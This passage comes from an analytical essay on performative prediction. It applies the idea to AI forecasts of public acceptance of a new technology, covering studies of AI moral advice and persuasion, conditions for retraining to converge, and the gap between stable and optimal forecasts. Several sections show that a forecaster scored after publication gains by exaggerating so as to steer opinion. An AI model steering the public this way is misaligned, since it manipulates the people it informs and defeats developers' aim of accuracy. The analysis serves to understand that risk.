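A launch either happens or does not, so its effect on acceptance changes gradually with the forecast only if the company's chance of launching does. Suppose that launching the simulation service raises acceptance by 6 points, and that the chance of a launch rises from 20% to 80% as the forecast rises from 50% to 70%. Over that 20-point range, the launch effect adds 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 points on average, which is a slope of 0.18. If the company instead launched only when the forecast reached 60%, R would jump by 6 points there. These numbers are invented,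 and nobody appears to have measured how much a launch changes the acceptance share of a new technology.

### Advice and argument from an AI

People who ask an AI about a moral question often move toward its answer. In 2023 Krügel and colleagues gave 767 Americans a statement for or against sacrificing one life to save five, and attributed it to either ChatGPT or a human moral advisor. Their own answers tended to agree with the statement, although 80% said it had not influenced them, according to Scimex's *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?*.

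Later experiments used more ordinary problems. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, asked 189 people about situations such as promising an uncle an old laptop for $200 and then finding it would sell online for $300. Participants read advice written by GPT-4o that favored either the selfish or the generous choice. The advice made a difference of about 13 points on a 100-point scale between the two choices. Whether participants thought the advice came from an AI or a philosopher made no significant difference.

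In another experiment, with 663 people, Landes and colleagues varied the reasons given for a recommendation. A bare recommendation to take the selfish option moved people about 7 points toward it, and adding sensible reasons did not significantly increase the effect. Krügel and co-authors found the same in *Justification optional*, which tested 1,269 people. A published acceptance share also comes without reasons. If readers take "70% will accept this" as a recommendation, they might follow it without hearing any argument for the service, though none of these experiments tested that.

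Someone who moves from strongly to mildly favoring the generous choice has changed their rating but not their verdict, so a 13-point difference in ratings is not the same as a 13-point difference in acceptance share. The number of verdicts that change depends on how many people start near the middle of the scale.

*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports that 6,896 people in 12 countries trusted AI advisors less than human ones but still moved their verdicts toward the AI's advice. They moved most toward advice based on moral rules.

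Whole conversations can have broader effects. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots from GPT-4o, one that reasoned from moral rules and one that reasoned from overall consequences. They had 124 people discuss 20 dilemmas with one or the other. People who had talked to the rule-based chatbot then leaned more toward rules than the other group, by 0.90 standard deviations right afterward and 0.53 two weeks later. Those who had talked to the consequence-based chatbot leaned more toward consequences, by 0.98 and then 0.73. Participants judged the same dilemmas each time, so the differences may have lasted partly because people remembered their earlier answers.

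In a second experiment, 274 Americans judged the dilemmas and then rated 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had not discussed, including legal euthanasia and compulsory organ donation. The rule-based chatbot strengthened people's leaning toward rules, which lowered their agreement with 10 of the 11 policies. The consequence-based chatbot had no such effect on any policy. Lyu and colleagues think people who focus on rules prefer the status quo because they want to avoid the risk of endorsing something wrong. An AI could therefore change people's acceptance of a new option without mentioning it, and an AI that emphasizes moral rules might make the public less accepting of new options in general.

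*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study, found that a chatbot could move people's verdicts in either direction. Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were, from 1 to 9. The chatbot then argued for leniency if a rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. Where it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. Where it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. The chatbot always pushed people toward the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people rate something twice. Teng and colleagues say their extra analyses rule this out as the explanation, but the sample is small. Effects on how severely people wanted to punish the acts were inconsistent.

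Two weeks is a short time to test whether a new moral opinion lasts. The longest test of current models covered policy issues. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 argue for positions on 10 British policy questions in written conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. The models were more persuasive than champion debaters and professional fundraisers, apparently because they could fit in far more factual claims. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

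When the researchers surveyed 2,782 of the people again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. A poll taken right after such conversations would therefore be very misleading about opinion a year later. Changes in moral opinion might last longer, but nobody appears to have tracked them for that long.

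These effects would contribute to a slope only if the AI's arguments depended on its forecast, but the AI argued for a fixed position regardless of any forecast. Suppose an assistant argues for the simulation service when it forecasts majority acceptance and against it otherwise, and a tenth of the public discusses the service with it. If the effect in each direction matched Hackenburg and colleagues' 12.9 points, R would jump by 0.1 × 25.8, or about 2.6 points, at a forecast of 50%. Ten months later, with no further conversations, the jump would be about 0.4 points.

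### Backlash

A forecast of acceptance could also lower acceptance. People may resent a prediction about their own morals, or decide to oppose an option before it becomes normal. This would reduce the slope, and a strong enough backlash would make it negative.

Direct evidence for such a reaction is weak. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, traces the idea to studies from the 1950s and 1960s in which people's opinions moved away from a message, a reaction psychologists called a boomerang effect. Later experiments have found no reliable tendency for people to move away from sources they dislike or sources whose opinions are far from their own.

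Some apparent backlash against AI may be inconsistency in people's answers. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), people changed their stance in the opposite direction to the AI's in 19.3% of cases. But this figure includes people who gave up a view the AI had just supported, and resentment of the AI doesn't obviously explain all of those changes. In the kidney experiments of Keswani and colleagues, people sometimes contradicted their usual answers when no one was trying to influence them.

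The clearest reversal in the recent experiments on AI advice came from absurd arguments. In Landes and colleagues' third experiment, the AI recommended selling the laptop online because laptops become sentient and feel underappreciated, and people moved about 7 points away from its recommendation. The researchers had not predicted this and advise caution about it. People were probably reacting to the nonsense, so the result is weak evidence of how they would react to a plausible forecast they dislike.

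An average slope can hide backlash in part of the public. Suppose 85% of people follow a forecast with a slope of 0.2, while 15% move against it with a slope of −0.25. The overall slope is 0.85 × 0.2 − 0.15 × 0.25 = 0.13, almost exactly what Rothschild and Malhotra measured, so their average is compatible with a sizable minority of Palacio-Vera's "hermits." If the hermits belonged mostly to one religious or political group, a published forecast could divide that group from everyone else while barely changing the national acceptance share.

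### From an experiment to a whole public

Everyone in a survey experiment sees the forecast, but most of the public never sees most forecasts. If one person in five sees the forecast and nobody passes it on, a slope of 0.14 falls to about 0.03. Those who do see it may only glance at a headline, and may see a competing forecast the next day. In their work on persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues similarly note that few people outside a paid study will spend 14 minutes arguing with an AI about policy, and that how many people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is.

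Other differences could make the real effect larger. A forecast can be published every week, and people who change their minds talk to others who never saw it. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) simulated social networks in which 60% of users had an AI that altered the opinions they expressed. The long-run change in average opinion was up to 8.9 times the AI's average one-off bias. The change was larger when users were less stubborn, and largest when opinion was almost evenly divided but the AI favored the smaller side. Opinion about an unfamiliar option may well be both divided and easy to change. But this is a simulation, and the amplification depends on how strongly the simulated users influence each other.

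People might also trust a forecaster with a good record more than a number in a survey. Landes and colleagues tested something similar in an experiment with 490 people. Half of them first saw an AI advisor give useless advice, such as recommending interpretive dance and potted plants to someone whose teammates weren't doing their share. They rated this AI as much less trustworthy, but its later advice on a moral dilemma influenced them about as much as a good advisor's did. This suggests reputation matters less than one might expect.

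Forecasts may differ from advice. People can judge whether advice makes sense, but they can't check a figure of 70% that way, so they must rely mostly on the forecaster's record. No published experiment appears to have compared a trusted and a distrusted forecaster of moral opinion. If trust increases the slope, a forecaster that becomes known for accurate private forecasts will have more influence over opinion when it starts to publish them.

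## Repeated retraining and stable forecasts

A forecaster that doesn't know how the public will react can correct its forecast afterward. In the invented example, the forecaster publishes the survey result of 45%, and a new poll shows that 52.5% of the public accepts the simulation service. The forecaster would naturally correct its forecast to 52.5%. But publishing that figure also moves opinion, so the next poll shows 56.25%, and the forecast needs correcting again.

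This is retraining, the usual way to maintain a predictive model whose data keep changing. Perdomo and colleagues formalize it as a loop:

1. Deploy the current model, θₜ.
2. Observe the data that follow, which have the distribution D(θₜ).
3. Fit the model with the lowest average loss on those data, call it θₜ₊₁, and start again.

When the forecast is a single acceptance share, deploying it means publishing it. The single forecast that minimizes squared error over a set of yes-or-no verdicts is the fraction that are yes, so refitting sets the next forecast to the latest poll result, pₜ₊₁ = R(pₜ), where R(pₜ) is the share of yes verdicts after pₜ is published.

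### From 45% to 60%

In the invented example, R(p) = 0.30 + 0.5p, and the loop runs as follows.

| Round | Published forecast | Acceptance that results | Forecast's distance from 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 52.5% | 15 points |
| 2 | 52.5% | 56.25% | 7.5 points |
| 3 | 56.25% | 58.1% | 3.75 points |
| 4 | 58.1% | 59.1% | 1.9 points |
| 5 | 59.1% | 59.5% | 0.9 points |

The distance from 60% halves every round because the slope of R is 0.5. The corrections stop at 60%, since 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.60. A model is performatively stable if, on the data that follow its deployment, no other available model has a lower loss. A forecast of 60% meets this definition because refitting it to the next poll gives 60% again.

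The forecaster ends up exactly right, but the first survey found only 45% acceptance, and nobody could work out that figure from the later polls alone.

When the response is a straight line, R(p) = a + bp, the stable forecast is a/(1 − b), so the slope largely determines how far retraining moves opinion. Suppose again that a published forecast of 30% would leave acceptance at 45%. With a slope of 0.14, the average in Rothschild and Malhotra's experiment, retraining would end at 47.4%. With a slope of 0.31, their estimate for people who began undecided, it would end at 51.7%, and acceptance would become the majority view.

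### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model under three conditions:

- The loss is strongly convex in the model's parameters. Its graph curves upward everywhere, like a bowl, with a curvature of at least γ. Any set of data then has exactly one best model.
- The loss is smooth. Its slope, meaning how fast the loss changes as the parameters change, shifts by at most β for each unit of change in the data or the parameters.
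- The sensitivity ε is below γ/β.

Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable model by εβ/γ or less.

The proof compares two possible deployments, θ and φ. Write G(θ) and G(φ) for the models that refitting would produce after each.

1. By the definition of sensitivity, the two resulting sets of data differ by at most ε‖θ − φ‖.
2. Because the loss is smooth, the slope of the average loss at any given model differs between the two sets of data by at most εβ‖θ − φ‖.
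3. G(φ) is the best model for the data that follow φ, so the slope there is zero on those data. On the data that follow θ, the slope at G(φ) is therefore at most εβ‖θ − φ‖.
4. Because the loss is strongly convex, its slope grows by at least γ per unit of distance from the lowest point. G(φ) must therefore lie within (εβ/γ)‖θ − φ‖ of G(θ).

Refitting brings any two models closer together when εβ/γ is below 1. The Banach fixed-point theorem then guarantees that exactly one stable model exists and that retraining converges to it from any starting point.

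For one published share, the squared error is (y − p)², and its slope with respect to p is 2(p − y). This slope changes by 2 for each unit of p, so γ = 2, and by 2 for each unit of y, so β = 2. Their ratio is 1, so retraining converges if the slope of R is strictly between −1 and 1 everywhere.

The slopes from survey experiments are well below 1. The highest upper confidence limit in Rothschild and Malhotra's results was 0.45. If people react to a forecast of moral opinion about as strongly as they reacted to those polls, retraining will settle quickly. A gap of 15 points falls below one point after two refits at a slope of 0.14, four at 0.5, 26 at 0.9 and 270 at 0.99. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that the number of rounds grows without limit as εβ/γ approaches 1.

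Retraining can settle even when the theorem's condition is not met. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank that scores loan applicants, using 18,357 real credit records and assuming that applicants respond by adjusting features such as their number of credit lines. Retraining settled within a few rounds for small values of ε, although only one of the values they tried, 0.01, met the condition. It failed to settle when ε was large.

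*Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) later relaxed the conditions for cases where some of the data would be the same whatever the model. If a fraction α of the data does not react, the factor εβ/γ shrinks to (1 − α)εβ/γ. For example, if only one person in five saw a forecast and the slope among those people were 2, the overall slope would be 0.4, so retraining would still converge.

Neural networks need a different argument because their loss is not convex in their parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) requires strong convexity only in the predictions, which squared error satisfies, but it sets a stricter limit on how much the data can change in response to the model. One consequence is that any kind of case that appears under one model must also be possible under every other. This condition matters little for a single published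 share, where the forecast is the only parameter, but more for a system that predicts each person's verdict, since a public that starts voicing a new kind of objection could violate it.

### What each condition prevents

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is missing. A forecaster could lose one of them, strong convexity, just by choosing a different measure of error.

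Suppose the forecaster minimizes the absolute error |y − p| instead of the squared error. If a share s of the public accepts the service, the average absolute error is s(1 − p) + (1 − s)p. This is linear in p, so the best forecast is 100% when most people accept and 0% when most reject. Suppose also that the public reacts only mildly against forecasts, with R(p) = 0.6 − 0.2p. After a forecast of 0%, 60% accept the service, so the forecaster switches to 100%. Then only 40% accept, so the forecaster switches back to 0%, and the cycle repeats forever. With squared error and the same public, a forecast of 45% moves to 51%, then 49.8%, and soon settles at 50%.

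The counterexample published by Perdomo and colleagues works in the same way. Its loss is linear in the parameter, and retraining jumps between −1 and 1 no matter how weakly the data react. To show why smoothness matters, they use a loss with a kink. A small change in the data can change the slope of this loss abruptly, and retraining again jumps between two values forever.

*Performative Prediction* illustrates the limit on sensitivity with squared error and an outcome equal to 1 + εθ, where θ is the forecast and ε is the sensitivity. At ε = 1, every refit adds 1 to the forecast, so no stable forecast exists. When ε is above 1, the forecasts go to infinity unless they start exactly at the stable value. Forecasts of an acceptance share can't do this, because the share must stay between 0 and 1. But if the public reacts strongly enough, they can oscillate or settle at a point that depends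 on where they started.

### Forecasts that swing

Suppose the public reacts against forecasts, so that each ten-point rise in forecast acceptance lowers actual acceptance by twelve points: R(p) = 1.1 − 1.2p, cut off at 0 and 1. A forecast of 50% would come true. But if the forecaster starts at 45% and refits after each outcome, the forecasts run 45%, 56%, 42.8%, 58.6%, each 1.2 times as far from 50% as the one before. The thirteenth refit gives a forecast of 100%, after which nobody accepts the service. From then on the forecasts alternate between 0% and 100%, and each is wrong by 100 percentage points.

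Smaller corrections fix this. If the forecaster moves only halfway from its old forecast to the new poll result, its forecasts become 45%, 50.5%, 49.95%, 50.005%. This is an example of repeated gradient descent, which changes the parameters a little in the direction that reduces the loss instead of jumping to the best fit.

Gradient descent has the same general limit as full retraining, though. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020) proved in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* that it converges whenever ε is below γ/β, given a suitable step size. They also showed that at or above that limit, it fails on some problems for every choice of step sizes. Halfway corrections work in the example because the public moves against the forecast. If the public instead amplifies the forecast, with a slope above 1, the poll result lies further from the stable forecast than the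 published forecast did, so moving part of the way toward the poll result still leads away from the stable forecast, only more slowly.

Another remedy is regularization, which adds a penalty for large predictions. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyzes retraining when outcomes depend linearly on predictions, as they do in the invented example. With a penalty of δp², each new forecast is the latest poll result divided by 1 + δ. Retraining converges if the absolute value of the slope is below 1 + δ, so a large enough penalty makes it converge for any slope.

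The penalty stabilizes the forecast but makes it false. For the swinging public, a penalty with δ = 0.5 leads to a stable forecast of 40.7%, after which 61.1% accept the service. Hardt shows that regularized predictions still keep the right proportions to one another if people react equally strongly to all of them. This would help a forecaster compare many options, but here only one share is published, so there are no proportions to preserve. A forecaster that knows the slope can convert 40.7% back into the correct 50%, but it could also use the slope to calculate 50% directly.

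### Several stable forecasts

A public that amplifies forecasts can have more than one stable forecast. Suppose that

R(p) = p − 2(p − 0.2)(p − 0.5)(p − 0.8).

The subtracted product is zero at 20%, 50% and 80%, so each of these forecasts would come true. If the first survey finds 45% acceptance, retraining lowers the forecast to 44.1%, then 43.1%, then 41.9%. The forecast reaches 29% after ten rounds of retraining and 20% after twenty. If the first survey finds 55%, the forecast reaches 71% after ten rounds and 80% after twenty.

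A forecast of 50% is performatively stable here, which means only that a model giving this forecast reproduces itself when retrained. Retraining does not bring nearby forecasts to 50%, because the slope of R there is 1.18 and each refit magnifies any small departure. At 20% and 80% the slope is 0.64, so each refit brings nearby forecasts closer to those values.

The first forecast therefore decides the verdict. Sampling error could easily lead first surveys in two countries with identical publics to find 49% and 51% acceptance. If all later polls were exact, acceptance would end up at 20% in one country and 80% in the other, yet no forecast in either would miss the next poll by more than about 2 points. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, so someone checking each forecast against the next poll would see nothing unusual while opinion moved by about 30 points.

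Two forecasts can both come true only if the public's acceptance rises between them by exactly as much as the forecast does, so the average slope between them must be 1. No experiment on published opinion figures has found a reaction nearly that strong. A trusted forecaster that publishes every month may have a larger effect than showing a survey participant a figure once, but the reaction would still have to be several times stronger than the measured one. There can also be two stable forecasts if R jumps, as it does when a company launches at a cutoff.

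### Finding a stable forecast when reactions are strong

When the forecast is a single percentage and the poll result varies continuously with it, a forecaster can find a stable forecast by bisection, however strongly people react. It first publishes 50%. If the poll result is higher, a stable forecast must lie above 50%, so it publishes 75% next. If the result is lower, it publishes 25%. Each publication halves the remaining range, so ten narrow it to a tenth of a percentage point. In the original example, the first four forecasts would be 50%, 75%, 62.5% and 56.25%.

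This is efficient but hard to justify to the public. The forecaster would publish 75% with no reason to believe it, which would temporarily raise acceptance to 67.5%. With ordinary retraining, the forecaster at least always publishes the latest evidence.

Bisection also doesn't extend easily to models with many parameters. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that when εβ/γ is above 1, finding even an approximately stable model is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a game, which has no known efficient method. This holds even when the loss is quadratic and the data respond linearly. A forecaster that publishes separate numbers for hundreds of groups, each of which reacts to the others' numbers, could face this problem.

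A forecaster can avoid this difficulty by picking at random from several models. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, call such a mixture stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces. A forecaster can find a stable mixture by refitting to all past data instead of only the latest, then picking at random among the models it has deployed. For a strongly convex loss, such as squared error on one share, this method is guaranteed to work however people react, even if their reaction to the forecast has jumps.

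In the earlier example of a public that reacts against newspaper headlines, acceptance is 80% after a forecast below 50% and 20% otherwise. Ordinary retraining from a forecast of 45% gives forecasts of 80%, 20%, 80%, 20% and so on. If the forecaster instead publishes the average of all polls so far, the forecasts are 45%, 80%, 50%, 40%, 50%, 44%, 50%, and they gradually approach 50%. In the long run, no fixed forecast would have done noticeably better against the same polls. But every poll is either 80% or 20%, so a forecast near 50% misses by about 30 points each time.

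Such a mixture can take many deployments to find. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo point out that a large social media platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. Their method repeatedly cuts down the space of possible models, much as bisection does. The number of deployments it needs grows roughly with the number of parameters times the logarithm of the desired precision, which is close to the fewest possible when that precision is high. They also show that if εβ/γ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the models in such a mixture gives a single stable model.

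### Polling error and how often to publish

The discussion so far has assumed that polls are exact. With a poll of 1,000 people, sampling error typically shifts the result by about 1.5 points, and the published forecast includes that error. In the invented example, the forecasts would keep moving around 60%, typically 1.8 points away, instead of settling there. For models in general, Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining on samples gets close to the stable model and stays close if ε is less than half of γ/β and each round has enough data. But the amount of data their proof requires grows exponentially with the number of features.

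Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compared two ways of using data as they arrive. Under greedy deployment, the forecaster updates the model after every observation and deploys it immediately. Under lazy deployment, the forecaster makes many updates before deploying again. Both converge under the usual conditions, but lazy deployment needs fewer deployments and more data. In their experiments, greedy deployment generally did better when deploying a model changed the data only slightly, and lazy deployment did better when it changed the data a lot.

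For an acceptance share, greedy deployment would be a website that updates its forecast after each new response, and lazy deployment would be a yearly report based on a large survey. Judged only by speed of convergence, the website seems better, because reactions in opinion experiments are weak. But every publication is also another intervention in public opinion.

Waiting to poll may also change the response a forecaster measures. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, most of an AI's persuasive effect had faded by the time of the follow-up survey. If the effect of a published forecast fades in the same way, a forecaster that polls the next day will measure a steeper response than one that waits a year. If the slope is 0.5 the next day and 0.14 a year later, the daily forecaster's predictions would move toward 60%, and the yearly forecaster's toward about 47%. Nobody has measured how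 quickly the effect of a forecast fades, so it's unclear how much this matters.

Sometimes the forecaster can stop retraining early. Hardt shows that when the response is a straight line, three successive forecasts are enough to calculate the slope and the stable point. In the invented example, the forecasts 45%, 52.5% and 56.25% differ by 7.5 points and then by 3.75, so the slope is 3.75/7.5 = 0.5. The constant is then 0.525 − 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.30, and the stable forecast is 0.30/0.5 = 60%.

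In practice, this method needs very large polls. With 1,000 people in each, sampling error would typically make the estimated slope wrong by about 0.3, which is more than the average slope that Rothschild and Malhotra measured. The method also assumes that nothing else is changing opinion. Hardt notes that if the public is warming to the service for other reasons, the ratio of successive changes no longer gives the slope.

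### A forecast that its own data cannot refute

At a stable point, the data give the forecaster no reason to change its model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs. If the forecaster publishes 60% and then polls the public and finds 60%, its forecast was accurate, but it can't infer that 60% would have accepted the service without the forecast.

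There is still a good case for stable forecasts, and the strongest argument is honesty. A forecaster that knows R and publishes the original 45% knows that the number will be false once people have read it. A stable forecast is the only kind it can publish and still believe. Also, with retraining, no forecast is chosen for its effect on the public, because each refit treats the latest data as given, though the forecasts may still move opinion a long way, as the example shows.

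Stability is also easy to check. An auditor collects data under the current model, fits the best model to them, and tests whether the current one does equally well. For a published share, this takes only one good poll. Kehrenberg and colleagues contrast stability with performative optimality, which an auditor can confirm only by working out how every other model would perform on the data it would produce.

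The check is easy partly because it leaves out a lot. The forecasters at 20% and 80% in the two identical countries would both pass. A stable model may also perform badly compared with models that nobody has tried. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs a problem in which the only stable model has the highest performative risk of all available models, by a margin that can be made arbitrarily large. This can happen even when reactions are weak enough for retraining to converge, and retraining then converges to the worst model.

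The paper's example uses a specially designed loss. Squared error on a single share s is less dangerous because a stable forecast always matches the poll. Its only remaining loss is s(1 − s), which comes from disagreement among the public and cannot exceed 0.25.

A more serious problem for moral verdicts is that an accurate forecast may have caused its own outcome, as Merton saw in the bank's collapse. In the invented example, only the first survey shows that acceptance used to be 45%, and a forecaster that refits to the latest data alone discards that survey after the first round. Even a forecaster that kept it could not tell from the polls whether the forecasts had caused the change, because a public that was slowly coming to accept the service for other reasons could produce the same results.

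## Optimal forecasts and the incentive to steer opinion

A forecaster that retrains takes each poll result as given. It could instead work out how the public would react to each forecast it might publish, and choose the one with the lowest performative risk, meaning the lowest error once people have reacted. That forecast would be performatively optimal. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and anticipates the other's response.

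In the invented example, the optimal forecast is that 100% of the public will accept the simulation service. Only 80% then accept it, so the forecast is wrong by 20 points. Its average error is still lower than that of the stable 60% forecast, which is exactly right.

### Why the false forecast scores better

The loss is (y − p)², averaged over people's verdicts. After a forecast of p, a fraction R(p) of the public accepts the service, and each of these people adds a loss of (1 − p)². Everyone else adds p². The performative risk is therefore

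PR(p) = R(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − R(p))p² = R(p)(1 − 2p) + p².

With R(p) = 0.30 + 0.5p, the p² terms cancel and the risk is 0.30 − 0.1p. The risk falls as the forecast rises, so the best forecast is the highest one possible.

As with a private forecast, the expected squared error is s(1 − s), which comes from disagreement among the public, plus (s − p)², which comes from the gap between the forecast p and the acceptance share s.

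| Forecast | Acceptance that results | Error from disagreement | Error from missing the share | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 45% | 52.5% | 0.249 | 0.006 | 0.255 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

Near-unanimous opinion is easier to predict because a single number can match almost everyone's verdict. Raising the forecast from 60% to 100% adds 0.04 to the error from missing the actual share, but it also makes people agree more, which reduces the error from disagreement by 0.08.

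This forecaster does not prefer acceptance for its own sake. Suppose a second public is more skeptical, with R(p) = 0.20 + 0.5p. The risk is then 0.20 + 0.1p, so the optimal forecast is 0%, after which 20% accept the service. Given the same forecast, the two publics' acceptance rates differ by only 10 points. Stable forecasts would leave them 20 points apart, at 60% and 40%, and optimal forecasts would leave them 60 points apart, at 80% and 20%.

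The extreme forecasts depend on people believing them, and hardly anyone would believe that 100% of the public will accept a controversial service. If the first public stopped reacting to increases in the forecast above 80%, the optimal forecast would be 80%, and 70% would accept. The forecaster would still exaggerate, but by 10 points instead of 20.

A forecast can also reduce error by changing how much outcomes vary, without changing their average. In an example from Miller and colleagues, outcomes average μ regardless of the forecast, but their standard deviation is ε times the forecast. The stable forecast is μ, while the optimal one is μ/(1 + ε²). At ε = 1, the optimal forecast is half the true average.

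### Learning and steering

A forecaster can lower its performative risk by learning about the public as it is, or by steering the public toward opinions that are easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two with an identity. Let φ be the model now in use and θ a possible replacement, and write Risk(θ, D(φ)) for the average loss of θ on the data that φ produces. Then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

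The first term is the new model's loss on current data, the only quantity that ordinary machine learning is designed to reduce. The bracket is the change in that loss when deploying the new model changes the data. If the bracket is negative, steering has lowered the model's loss.

Suppose the forecaster currently publishes 60% and considers switching to 100%. Against the current public, in which 40% reject the service, a forecast of 100% would have an average error of 0.40. Publishing it would lower the error to 0.20, so the steering term is −0.20.

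Small exaggerations also reduce the error. A forecast of 61% would have an error of 0.2401 on the current public, 0.0001 more than the stable forecast's. But publishing it moves opinion enough to reduce that error by 0.0011. At a stable forecast, the error added by a small departure grows with the square of the departure, while the reduction from steering opinion grows in proportion to it. A small enough departure in the right direction therefore lowers the error overall, unless people don't react or the stable forecast is exactly 50%.

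If people react against forecasts, the forecaster gains by moving the forecast toward 50% instead. With R(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p, the stable forecast is again 60%. The optimal forecast is 57.5%, and 61.25% then accept.

An AI could learn to steer opinion even if its developers only wanted accuracy. Perdomo and colleagues point out that any performative prediction problem can be recast as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions score best. If developers trained a forecaster this way, using errors measured after publication, they would reward both learning and steering. A forecaster that merely refits to the latest poll reduces only the first term of the identity.

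### A coin that reacts to predictions

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to compare the two kinds of solution. Each case has a feature x equal to 1 or −1. A model predicts that the probability of heads is ½ + θx, and the actual probability is ½ + μx + εθx, where μ is the coin's own bias and ε is the strength of the feedback.

The prediction comes true if θ = μ + εθ, which gives the stable parameter:

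θ = μ/(1 − ε).

To find the optimal parameter, substitute the prediction and the actual probability into the squared error. The performative risk simplifies to ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ². If ε is below ½, this is lowest at

θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

The optimal parameter is larger than the stable one whenever ε is positive, so the optimal model exaggerates the coin's bias. For example, with μ = 0.1, ε = 0.25 and x = 1, the stable model predicts a 63.3% chance of heads, and heads comes up 63.3% of the time. The optimal model predicts 70%, but heads comes up 65% of the time.

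A published acceptance share behaves the same way when the response R is linear. Here θ is the forecast's distance from 50%, ε is the slope of R, and μ is how far acceptance would be from 50% if the forecast were 50%. In the invented example, μ is 0.05 and ε is 0.5, so the denominator 1 − 2ε is zero. The formula then gives no finite optimum, and the best forecast is the maximum, 100%.

### How strongly people have to react

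The incentive to exaggerate is tiny at the slopes experiments have measured. The table assumes, as before, that a forecast of 30% would leave acceptance at 45%. The first two slopes are Rothschild and Malhotra's estimates for everyone and for people who began undecided. A slope of 0.45 is the highest compatible with their results for the undecided.

| Slope | Stable forecast | Optimal forecast | Acceptance after the optimal forecast | Error saved by steering |
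|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 47.4% | 46.9% | 47.4% | 0.00002 |
| 0.31 | 51.7% | 53.2% | 52.2% | 0.00008 |
| 0.45 | 57.3% | 90% | 72% | 0.011 |
| 0.50 | 60% | 100% | 80% | 0.04 |

At a slope of 0.14, the optimal forecast is half a point from the stable one, and no realistic poll could detect the reduction in expected loss. The optimal forecast moves to the extremes only as the slope approaches ½.

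Miller and colleagues proved that a similar threshold applies to models in general. If the sensitivity is at most γ/(2β), half the limit for retraining, the performative risk is convex, so its graph has no separate valleys and a search that keeps moving downhill will reach the optimum. The theorem also requires that the data produced by a model halfway between two others be no harder to predict than an even mixture of the data from those two, and likewise for other proportions. Yes-or-no verdicts with a straight-line response meet this condition. For squared error, γ/β is 1, so the threshold is a slope of ½. At that slope, the risk in the invented example is a straight line.

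When the slope is between ½ and 1, retraining still converges, but possibly to the worst forecast available. If R(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p, retraining settles at 50%, where the average error is 0.25. Every other forecast would have a lower error, and forecasts of 0% and 100% would each have an error of 0.10.

Perdomo and colleagues proved a limit on how far apart the two solutions can be:

distance between stable and optimal models ≤ 2L_z ε/γ.

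L_z is the most the loss can change per unit change in the data. For squared error, if outcomes can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, L_z is 2 and γ is 2. With a slope of 0.5, the bound on the distance between the two forecasts is then 1, or 100 percentage points. This is uninformative, because two forecasts between 0% and 100% can never be further apart than that. Since verdicts are only ever 0 or 1, L_z can be set to 1, which lowers the bound to 50 points. The actual distance is 40 points. Miller and colleagues warn that L_z is often large enough to make the bound useless.

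### Scoring against the poll result

The developers can remove the incentive to exaggerate by comparing the forecast with the acceptance share instead of with each person's verdict. The loss is then (R(p) − p)². At the stable forecast of 60% the loss is zero, the lowest possible value, so the stable forecast is also optimal. A forecast of 100% would have a loss of 0.04.

For a private forecast, the same prediction is best under both measures, because they differ only by s(1 − s), which does not depend on the prediction. When the forecast can change s, the forecaster can reduce this term by making people agree with one another.

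Real polls fall between the two cases. If a poll asks n people, the expected squared difference between its result and the forecast is s(1 − s)/n + (s − p)². Scoring against individual verdicts is the same as polling one person at a time. In the invented example, the optimal forecast is 100% with polls of one, 62.2% with polls of ten and 60.02% with polls of 1,000. An AI trained on one person's verdict at a time would therefore have the strongest incentive to steer opinion.

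This solution works less well when several forecasts are stable. If forecasts of 20%, 50% and 80% would each come true if published, all three have a loss of zero, so the score gives the forecaster no reason to prefer one, even though its choice decides the verdict. Stable and optimal forecasts can also differ again if the model is too simple to match every share. For example, a forecaster that has to publish one figure for two similar services will have less error if the public comes to judge them alike. Other scoring rules might help, but any rule has to deal with the forecaster's influence on the outcome.

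### Calibrated forecasts that explain nothing

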